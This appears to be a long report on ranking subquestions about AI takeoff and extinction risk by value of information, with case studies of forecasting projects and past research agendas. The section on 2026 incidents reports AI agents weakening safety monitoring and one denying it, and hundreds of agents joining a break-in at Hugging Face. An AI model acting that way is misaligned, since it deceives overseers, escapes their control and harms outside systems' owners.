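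Some of those uses could be harmful. A government might race for the lead if it saw evidence that takeoff will be fast. Suppose its doing so would mean a loss of 40 points on the foundation's scale, and would happen whenever the 80% accurate study pointed to a fast takeoff. A 44% chance of losing 40 points is an expected harm of 17.6 points, which is more than the 16.8 points the study is worth to the board. The foundation could keep the result private, but then outside experts couldn't check it and other funders couldn't use it. The estimate of harm would be mostly guesswork, so the staff should test whether a smaller figure would reverse the conclusion.

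Useful evidence may arrive after the decision, especially if the effect can't be measured until AI automates more research. If the board holds back part of the grant, it should agree now on what result would release the money. For example, it might pay for a larger standby team if software progress at a leading company doubles in speed. Agreeing in advance would avoid months of argument once the evidence arrived, but it only helps if the company publishes the figures in time.

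Some subquestions are valuable only together. Suppose takeoff will be fast only if the first doubling of software efficiency takes about a month and no more than five doublings remain. The staff give each condition an independent 30% chance, so the chance of a fast takeoff is 9% and the board prefers the doctoral programme. Learning that one condition holds raises the chance to 30%, still below the 36% at which the board would switch, so each answer is worth nothing alone. Learning both answers would lead the board to switch 9% of the time and gain 90 points each time, so the pair is worth 8.1 points. If each study uses resources worth 3 points, doing both leaves a net gain of 2.1 points. Doing the second only if the first condition holds reduces the expected resources used to 3.9 points and raises the net gain to 4.2.

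The calculation also leaves out explanations that nobody has listed. Runge and colleagues note that it may understate the value of information if the true explanation is very different from the listed ones, and overstate it if the truth is a mixture of them. The staff could set aside some money for open-ended research, but they can't use the formulas to work out how much.

### Rough scores

A full calculation may not be worth the effort, particularly for a long list of subquestions. A common shortcut among funders is to score each problem for importance (how much good would come from solving it), tractability (how much progress extra work would make) and neglect (how little work others are doing), then multiply the scores. AI Impacts has used another rough scheme, rating possible projects by hours of work and value.

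The staff can assign these scores in minutes, without agreeing on a table of payoffs. But the scores can give a high rank to a question that wouldn't affect the grant. The staff might score "Will the gap last five years or fifteen?" at 9 for importance, 4 for tractability and 8 for neglect, for a product of 288. "Will another funder pay for a standby team?" might score 3, 10 and 5, for a product of 150. The first question ranks higher even though both of its answers lead to the same grant, while the answer to the second could change the board's decision.

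Rough scores are also a crude measure of neglect. If there is a 70% chance that another group will publish the same result before the board meets, the study worth 16.8 points is worth about 5 to the foundation. That chance depends on who else is doing this particular study. Even in a crowded field, nobody may be working on the board's question.

The scoring can be simple and still focus on the decision. *Qualitative value of information provides a transparent and repeatable method* (Stantial, Lawson and colleagues, 2023) uses a qualitative version of value-of-information analysis to help wildlife managers decide where to spend limited resources on learning. The foundation's staff could start by writing down which grant the board would make after each plausible answer to a subquestion. If the grant is always the same, they should score that subquestion zero, unless it might matter in combination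 with another. They can then score the rest for how likely the choice is to change, how much the board would gain, and whether a study could report in time. On that basis, they should phone the other funder first, since the call costs almost nothing and could give them an answer the same day.

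## Rank subquestions by how far they would move beliefs

The foundation's staff could put a value on each study because their board has to choose between two projects. People who argue about AI often don't share a decision. An economist and a safety researcher may both want to know how fast takeoff will be, even if neither has money to spend and they disagree about what a good outcome is worth. They can still rank subquestions by *belief-based value of information*, which is how much they expect learning the answer to a subquestion to reduce uncertainty about the main question. They can calculate this from probabilities without assigning payoffs.

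### Uncertainty in bits

Suppose an analyst gives the main event a 10% chance and gives a 20% chance to an indicator, an earlier event that would be evidence about the main one. If the indicator happens, the chance of the main event rises to 30%. If it doesn't, the chance must fall to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the analyst is. For an event with probability *p*, it is:

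H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the chance is 50%, and zero when the analyst is certain. At 10% it is 0.469 bits. If the indicator happens, entropy rises to 0.881 bits, because 30% is closer to an even chance. If it doesn't happen, entropy falls to 0.286 bits. The weighted average of the two is 0.405 bits, so learning whether the indicator happens removes 0.064 bits on average, or 14% of the uncertainty.

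The same number comes from averaging the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

D(p, q) = p × log₂(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

The divergence is 0.222 bits if the indicator happens and 0.024 if it doesn't, which again averages 0.064. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to rank questions about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute. It reported each score as a percentage of the maximum, which is the entropy of the main question. This makes it easier to compare people with different starting beliefs, since someone who starts at 25% has about 70 times as much uncertainty to remove as someone who starts at 0.1%.

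An indicator that is unlikely to occur scores low even if it would change beliefs a lot. If an indicator had only a 1% chance of occurring but would make the main event certain, it would remove about 7% of the analyst's uncertainty, half as much as the indicator in the example.

A high score doesn't mean a question matters for a decision. The foundation's staff gave a fast takeoff a 40% chance, and the board would switch from the standby team to the doctoral programme if that chance fell below about 36%. Finding out whether small experiments are a good guide to large models would move the chance to 50% or 30%, which removes 3% of the uncertainty and is worth 4 points to the board. Another indicator might have a 10% chance of occurring, and move the chance of a fast takeoff to 70% if it occurred and to just under 37% if it didn't. That also removes 3% of the uncertainty, but the answer is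 worth nothing to the board because it would fund the standby team either way.

### How to build a conditional tree

A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network that shows how a few events at successive dates each change the probability of a final outcome. McCaslin and colleagues chose human extinction caused by AI before 2100 as the outcome, and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

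Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewer spent up to ten minutes explaining the method and promised $1,000 if the interview led to one of the project's most valuable questions. The interviewee then estimated the chance of extinction.

The interviewee spent most of the hour finding indicators, which are events that might happen by a given date and would greatly change their estimate of the chance of extinction. They brainstormed indicators for an early date, usually 2030, chose one, described it in more detail, and estimated the chance of extinction if it happened. They then did the same for two later dates. Each indicator had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, though for a later indicator this could be the chance given that an earlier one had happened. This rule excludes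 most of the dramatic but improbable events that people like to discuss.

Interviewees could leave the precise wording to a separate team, which drafted several versions of each question, looked for cases where a version would give the wrong answer, and considered how hard each would be to forecast. The team also adjusted thresholds if "yes" or "no" seemed almost certain. For example, one expert suggested that AI might lock many people out of some important part of life. The team turned this into a list of events, any of which would count if it happened by 2030. One was AI systems in some country cutting off at least 1% of the population from their money for a year. Another was AI preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from voting in a national election.

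The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom thought extinction unlikely, first spent about a minute on each. In later surveys, seven or eight of them spent about 20 minutes on each of 23 questions, 13 from the interviews and ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. For each question, they gave the probability that the indicator would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. The probability of extinction if the indicator didn't happen follows from these two numbers and their overall estimate of extinction risk.

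The survey checked forecasters' answers for consistency. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and an indicator a 50% chance can't consistently give extinction more than a 2% chance if the indicator happens. Forecasters often broke this rule at first.

Finally, seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four high-scoring indicators. On average, they would be about 11 times as worried if all four happened, and about a third as worried if none did. Asking about combinations shows whether indicators duplicate each other, but each added indicator doubles the number of combinations to consider.

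### The best questions and one unusual answer

Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that gap could more easily have arisen by chance (p = .10).

The table shows how much some of the questions would reduce each group's uncertainty about extinction. The concerned experts were a separate group of 11 people, and only four to six of them answered each question.

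| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
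| Experts think a pathogen that could cause extinction is feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading company's AI is found to have behaved deceptively | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| No AI is both generally capable and reliably aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence (from a platform) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters' best question would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty, and it doesn't resolve until 2050. The experts' best question would remove much more but doesn't resolve until 2070. Their best question for 2030 would remove only 1.26%.

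The exact ranking means little. After McCaslin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 ranked first because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That scenario therefore accounted for half of the person's estimated risk, and learning the answer would remove a quarter of their uncertainty. For the other seven people, it would remove an average of only about 0.5%.

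The comparison with popular questions also gave the interview questions an advantage. Most of the interview questions it included had already scored well in a first round, which relied partly on the same superforecasters. The researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity, and platforms don't try to collect questions that are informative about extinction. Only superforecasters rated all the platform questions. The experts rated two of them, and one came third on their whole list. The result is good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to informativeness, but weaker evidence that an hour-long interview is the best alternative.

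It is also hard to guess what would change someone else's mind. Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts well tried to predict which questions those experts would find informative. Their predictions for 2030 were worse than chance. A question the researchers picked at random from the bottom half of the list came second among the experts' questions for that year.

The method takes a lot of work. Experts were happy to give interviews but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend holding shorter interviews and writing only one or two questions from each.

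### Predicting one's own change of mind

The scores depend on people's predictions of how they would react to news. A superforecaster may say an event would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but find it less alarming than they expected when it happens. There is little research on whether people forecast their own reactions well.

Beliefs can also change for reasons that aren't in the tree. The superforecasters gave extinction an average chance of about 0.25% in July 2023. By the time they considered the 16 combinations in early 2024, one superforecaster had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the four indicators had resolved. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself might have caused this. Both estimates rose at least fourfold, which is more than most of the changes the superforecasters predicted for individual indicators.

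Predicting how an event would change someone's beliefs also doesn't show what the event would cause. If the United States passed strict AI laws, a forecaster might become more worried, even if the laws made AI safer, because their passage would suggest that something frightening had happened. This is the right forecast for ranking subquestions by how much they would move beliefs, but a funder deciding whether to campaign for the laws needs to know their effects.

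AI models could make the rating much cheaper. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading models regularly forecast disasters. In September 2026, their median forecast was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the chance rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.

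Models may be worse at conditional forecasts like this one than at ordinary forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat top people on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions, they did significantly worse. Experts Alexander interviewed thought models were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one thing, to see what that change causes.

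### Two camps, eight weeks

A ranking can also show which questions, once answered, would bring two people's beliefs closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in April and May 2023, in the eight-week project described in the opening section. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that might settle the matter. It had 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the sceptics as nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned group as AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well.

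The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, summarised that person's views, and suggested cruxes. The project collected about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for the best 33, and about an hour each on four questions.

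The groups' median forecasts started at 25% and 0.10% and barely converged. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed their change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI since OpenAI released GPT-4, so arguments from the other side probably explain only part of this small change.

### Which answers would narrow the gap

*Value of discrimination* measures how much two people's disagreement would be expected to shrink once they learned the answer to a crux:

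value of discrimination = G − [w × G₁ + (1 − w) × G₀]

*G* is their disagreement now, *G*₁ is their disagreement if the crux happens, and *G*₀ is their disagreement if it doesn't. The weight *w* combines their two probabilities for the crux. A negative result means they should expect to disagree more.

The best crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could acquire resources, avoid being shut down, and devise effective ways to copy themselves in the real world. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting both versions of the question. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, using invented names.

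| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the crux happens | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues find *w* by converting the two probabilities for the crux into odds, taking the geometric mean, and converting the result back to a probability, which gives 22%. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, 1 point less than now. The published reduction is 5.35%, slightly more than this arithmetic gives, because Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of percentage points.

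If the crux happened, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. The expected gap between them still shrinks because they think the crux probably won't happen, and Yael would be reassured if it didn't.

By Yael's own probabilities, the gap wouldn't shrink. Anyone with consistent forecasts expects their future forecast to equal their present one on average, because if they expected it to move in one direction, they should change it now. Yael's expected forecast falls only because the calculation uses a 22% chance of the crux, while Yael puts it at 31.5%. The value of discrimination for this pair therefore comes almost entirely from their disagreement about how likely the crux is.

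Some answers would be expected to push the groups further apart. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. The median concerned participant's own estimate would drop to 6% if they did and rise to 32% if they didn't, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change either way. This was the concerned group's most informative question for 2030. The sceptics' was whether the median superforecaster would come to give extinction at least a 5% chance. Both groups would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. Such questions score well, but they don't help a researcher decide what to study, because those people would also need a reason to change their minds.

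Two cruxes were more closely related to takeoff speed. One was whether, by 2030, there would be a month in which the computing power needed to match the best AI on a major benchmark fell a hundredfold. Recently, software efficiency has taken seven or eight months to double. The median concerned participant gave such a drop a 15% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 2%. Nearly everyone agreed that it would be a bad sign, which made this one of the better questions for narrowing the gap between the two groups.

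Participants disagreed about what very fast economic growth would mean. Asked to suppose that world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten said this would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said this would lower it, and four said this would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close, so better growth forecasts wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

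### Four explanations of the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the groups might disagree. They found moderate evidence against one of these, that the groups misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an exception. When the sceptics listed the concerned group's arguments, they left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics themselves had broken the same question down in the opposite way, arguing that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

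Different expectations for the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement between the two groups. Learning the answer to their own most informative question would reduce the median concerned participant's uncertainty by 5.3% and the median sceptic's by 9.5%. Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI before release.

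This is partly because a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%. If they did, their average future forecast would be above 0.1%. Better cruxes may exist, but we can't expect a short-term question to move such a person very far.

Long-term expectations explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the concerned group's median was 40% and the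 sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group placed most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The main question ended at 2100 and counted only extinction or near-permanent collapse, which made the groups look further apart than they were about whether AI would go badly.

The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. A commenter objected that nobody can call this a general worldview without checking whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects. Another pointed out that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because history can't supply an example. Repeating the exercise with the same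 people on a different topic would help test both objections.

### Cruxes and the incidents of 2026

Most of these questions have deadlines in 2030, but some could resolve early, and events in 2026 bear on several of them.

The answer to the question about deceptive AI in McCaslin and colleagues' set is probably already "yes". The question can resolve that way in three ways, the easiest being a public report by a leading company that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively or intentionally misrepresented its aims. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. On a plain reading, that counts. But OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, so a strict judge might want more evidence that the agent meant to deceive.

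In 2023 the superforecasters gave a 32% chance that this question would resolve "yes", and on average they expected a "yes" to make them 3.2 times as worried. That would raise their average estimate from about 0.25% to 0.8%. A few large answers seem to have pulled up the average change, and a typical superforecaster expected to change much less. The concerned experts gave "yes" a 66% chance and expected it to make them only 1.1 times as worried. Someone would have to ask the same people again to check whether their beliefs changed as they expected. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this as the questions resolve, beginning in 2030, but by then it will be hard to separate the effect of one incident from the effects of everything else that has happened.

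The best crux from the adversarial collaboration is harder to satisfy. METR investigated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and found that about 700 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had taken part. This shows that agents can coordinate an attack and get into outside systems, but the crux also requires METR or a similar group to conclude that models can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. If no such group reaches that conclusion by the end of 2030, Yael should become less worried, whatever else agents have done.

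Another crux was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. AI has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so the answer is very probably yes. Although both groups had thought this unlikely, it was a poor crux because they expected the answer to make little difference to their risk estimates. The concerned group's median risk was 20% if AI solved such problems and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% and 0.10%.

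We can't tell from newer surveys whether the participants updated as they had predicted. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But the panel had different members from the 2023 project and was asked about a less extreme disaster. Short-term accuracy doesn't yet favour either camp. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts in an earlier tournament did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

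### A smaller version for the foundation

The foundation's staff could do most of this in a week. They could interview one trustee who expects a fast takeoff, one who doesn't, and one who is unsure, and ask each for two indicators with at least a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Each trustee would then rate how far all six indicators would move their own beliefs, because colleagues are bad at guessing what would change each other's minds.

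The staff should show each trustee what their answers imply if the indicator doesn't happen. Suppose a trustee gives a fast takeoff a 40% chance and would raise it to 65% if software progress at a leading company doubled in pace by the end of 2027. If they give that doubling a 30% chance, they should lower their estimate of a fast takeoff to 29% if it doesn't happen. People easily forget to make this second update because no event prompts it. It matters for this grant because the board would prefer the doctoral programme at 29%.

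At least one indicator should resolve within a few months, so that the staff can compare each trustee's new forecast with the one that trustee predicted. If a trustee said a result would move them to 65% and they stay at 40% when it arrives, the staff should put less weight on that trustee's ratings of the other five indicators.

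## What past agendas and models led to

The foundation's trustees will write down their forecasts before the research begins, so the foundation will be able to check whether it changed their minds. People who broke down questions about AI in the past rarely kept such records. Their work often changed what others argued about, but there are few documented cases where it changed someone's conclusion, and fewer where it changed a decision.

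### A standard of proof

To show that breaking down a question changed someone's conclusion, we need records of their view before and after, and their own account of why it changed. We need the account because something else could have changed their view in the meantime. For example, someone who read a report on takeoff in 2023 probably also tried GPT-4 that year. Even with all three, we can't be certain, because people can be mistaken about their own reasons.

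Both records should use the same question, worded the same way. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), Katja Grace, who ran the research group AI Impacts, described a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When the question was about automating every occupation instead, the answer was about 120 years. Asking for the chance by a given year, rather than the year for a given chance, typically made the forecasts about a decade later. So a forecaster whose estimate appears to have moved by ten years may only have answered a differently worded question.

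It also matters whether a belief, a decision or the subject of debate changed. If a trustee's estimate of a fast takeoff falls from 60% to 45%, a belief has changed, but that trustee should still prefer the standby team to the doctoral programme, since the two are equally good at about 36%. If the estimate falls to 30% and the board funds the doctoral programme, a decision has changed too. If the trustees move from arguing about whether takeoff will be fast to arguing about how many doublings of software efficiency remain, the subject of debate has changed, even if nobody's forecast has. The new subject may be a better one, but the change is weak evidence that anyone has moved closer to the truth.

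### AI Impacts and its project lists

AI Impacts takes a broad question about the future of AI and keeps splitting it into smaller questions until they can be answered with data. Grace gives the example of asking whether there were fairly good cotton gins just before Eli Whitney's. The answer helps establish whether his famous invention was a sudden jump, which helps establish how often technologies jump. That frequency bears on whether AI will.

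Grace prefers projects that add a fact, because readers who weigh the arguments differently can still use it. But someone still has to combine the answers, and Grace told Filan that facts at this level are hard for other people to use unless they spend time on the broad question themselves.

AI Impacts' early lists gave each project a rough number of hours and a value, so "∑5 ∆8" meant about five hours of work and a value of 8. Later the staff scored projects in a spreadsheet by intuition, then debated the ones they disagreed about, which Grace found informative. Grace gave the most weight to how much a project might change their considered views on the broad questions, which is an informal estimate of belief-based value of information. AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published a comparison of its ratings with how long the projects took or what the staff learned from them, so we can't tell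 how good the ratings were.

The lists anticipated what later researchers would need. AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018) proposed measuring each part of an intelligence explosion separately, from research effort to scientific progress to better AI, and then modelling how fast the whole loop would run. Davidson's framework did much the same five years later. AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations* asked how much the field spends on hardware compared with researchers, a ratio that Ho and Whitfill still had to guess in 2025. It also suggested studying software for chess and for SAT solving, a standard kind of logic problem. Epoch AI later estimated the returns to research in both.

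None of this shows that the lists caused the later work. The clearest sign of influence is *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, which quotes an item from AI Impacts' list and sets out to answer it. In that case the list changed what somebody chose to study. The piece comes from the website of the forecaster Nuño Sempere, whom Grace thanks for an independent investigation of ship sizes and voyages around the world.

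### Ten large jumps in technology

The same item was part of AI Impacts' largest project on takeoff, the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. The project collected cases where a technology had suddenly moved far ahead of its past trend. For each case, the team extended the trend forward and counted how many years of ordinary progress had happened at once.

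By April 2020 the team had examined 38 trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of a trend clear enough to trust, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. Nuclear weapons are the most extreme example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

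Some jumps came from steady progress that didn't affect the record until it crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but they couldn't hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did, in 1919, it was around four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Other jumps depend on which trend the analyst assumes. The SS *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they followed the steeper curve that fits British warships of the time.

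The results can support very different starting estimates for AI. The large, clear jumps happened about once per thousand years of each trend, so someone who expects human-level AI in ten years might give a jump before then a 1% chance. But those jumps made up 14% of all the progress, so someone asking whether AI will pass the human level in a single jump might start from 14%. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but that overstates the share for technology in general because the team looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* made a rougher check of 50 technologies and estimated that about four would show a large, clear jump, but noted that even this was probably too many.

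Jumps turned out to be more common than Grace had thought, though still not that common. Grace had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few, but the team later came across many where it hadn't been looking. Grace doesn't give an earlier number, so we can't say how much Grace's view changed.

It's harder to show that the study changed anyone else's view of takeoff. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of a debate about takeoff, connects the arguments to Grace's study, which shows that the study became a reference point. But Grace told Filan in 2021 that people still claimed AI quickly passes human level on narrow tasks, although chess programs took about 50 years to get from amateur to superhuman play.

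Later work also made the answer less important, because it suggested that takeoff could be fast without a jump. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that takeoff will last less than a year and 60% that it will last less than five, even if progress is continuous. For the foundation, the most useful part of Grace's study may be a side observation. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. This still needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

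### Agendas from 2018 to 2023

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2018, covers the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and ideal governance. Its questions about measuring AI progress have fared best, because Epoch AI now tracks computing power and METR tracks the length of tasks AI can do. Others, such as what might start an international AI race, have no answer that anyone could record on a particular date.

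Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, published a list of research questions in 2022 that included how fast takeoff would be. Davidson's report addressed that question the next year. But Davidson also worked at Open Philanthropy and was already studying takeoff speed in 2022, so the list may have described work in progress. Neither agenda recorded what its readers believed before and after, so neither can meet the standard, but they may still have influenced which subjects people chose to work on.

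Sempere's 2023 list for Open Philanthropy, *AI safety forecasting questions*, is easier to check. It rates each question's importance from one to three stars. Letters beside the three-star questions indicate what to do with them, such as hold a forecasting tournament, make a rough estimate or commission longer research. A "resolution council" would judge the answer where no public source would give one.

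Events have since answered some of the questions. Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize each. Both questions had one star on the list. Nobody can yet say how long AI would take to go from automating 15% of the labour people did in 2023 to automating 60%, which was a three-star question. Questions about exam results and prizes were likely to be settled first, whatever their importance, because the outcomes are easy to observe. One three-star question may have an early answer, though. The question was whether a better way to assess AI than question-and-answer tests would exist by 2029, and METR's time horizons are a good candidate.

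### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*, shaped the debate about timelines more than any of these lists did. Cotra told Filan (2021) that "transformative AI" in the report means AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra's report first estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and with all the animal brains in evolutionary history, among others. It then uses trends in spending, the price of computing, and the efficiency of algorithms to forecast when somebody could afford that much computation. Cotra's median forecast was about 2050.

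Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares these inputs with what happened. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. The large error was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillion-fold increase, roughly the one at issue, takes about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one.

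Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of six image-recognition systems. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra lowered this figure, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no AI can do yet. Even 1.7 would have been much too low, because matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found that efficiency improves far more slowly on easy tasks than on hard ones.

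The mistake was in the part Cotra had studied least, as Cotra acknowledged in the report. Critics put a lot of effort into the biological comparisons, but Astral Codex Ten finds that using only the most plausible one, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that Cotra spent time on the wrong things, and Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. Hobbhahn also objected that the report used single values instead of distributions for important inputs. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

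Sempere's list shows how easy it would have been to repeat the error. It has 14 questions about the inputs to Cotra's model, 12 of them with one star. Its three-star question on efficiency is how much less computation researchers will need to match the best 2023 results on the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks. The benchmarks are mostly small datasets, and their tasks are much easier than anything at the frontier. Open Philanthropy might therefore have learned little about the models that mattered, even from a perfect answer.

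### Why Cotra's forecast moved

Cotra's later change of mind about AI timelines is the best-documented case here. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) compares new forecasts with those from 2020 and explains the differences. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reports the change to other readers.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
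| Year by which the chance is 50% | About 2050 | 2040 |
| Years over which the chance rises from 10% to 60% | 2032 to 2064 | 2026 to 2050 |

Cotra lists the reasons for the change roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for what the AI must be able to do. In 2020 Cotra had imagined an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 an AI that could automate most AI research seemed enough. If the field were ten years away from building an AI scientist, automated AI researchers that made it work ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

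The second reason is that an AI that speeds up AI research might not need to learn complicated new skills quickly. Cotra had thought transformative AI would need to, and that teaching it this ability could require practice tasks lasting hours each. The third reason, which follows from the first two, is that Cotra gave more weight to the possibility that language models scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough.

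Fourth, progress in AI would attract more investment and start to automate research, which the 2020 trends had left out. Cotra credits the investor and researcher Carl Shulman with raising this point and Davidson with the research behind it. Cotra lists evidence from new AI systems only after that: deep learning progress hadn't stalled, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. The last reason is that the 2020 report had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar could buy. At 3.6-fold growth a year, correcting this moves the forecast by less than two years. Cotra doesn't say how many years the other reasons move it.

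Because the 2020 report had separate inputs, Cotra could list the ones that had changed. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noticed that the list doesn't include a straightforward increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. A reader of Cotra's post had asked about this in the comments, mentioning more recent data in which efficiency doubled every year instead of every two and a half years. Cotra moved the forecast in the right direction but didn't correct its largest error, which was the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

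There are other reasons for caution. Cotra calls the numbers volatile and describes pressure both for and against a shorter forecast. Most people around Cotra already expected AI soon, and for two years Cotra had constantly heard that the 2020 forecast was too slow and hardly ever that it was too fast. But a large revision might make the original forecast look unreasonable. Neither pressure shows that the listed reasons were wrong, but each could have affected how much weight Cotra gave them.

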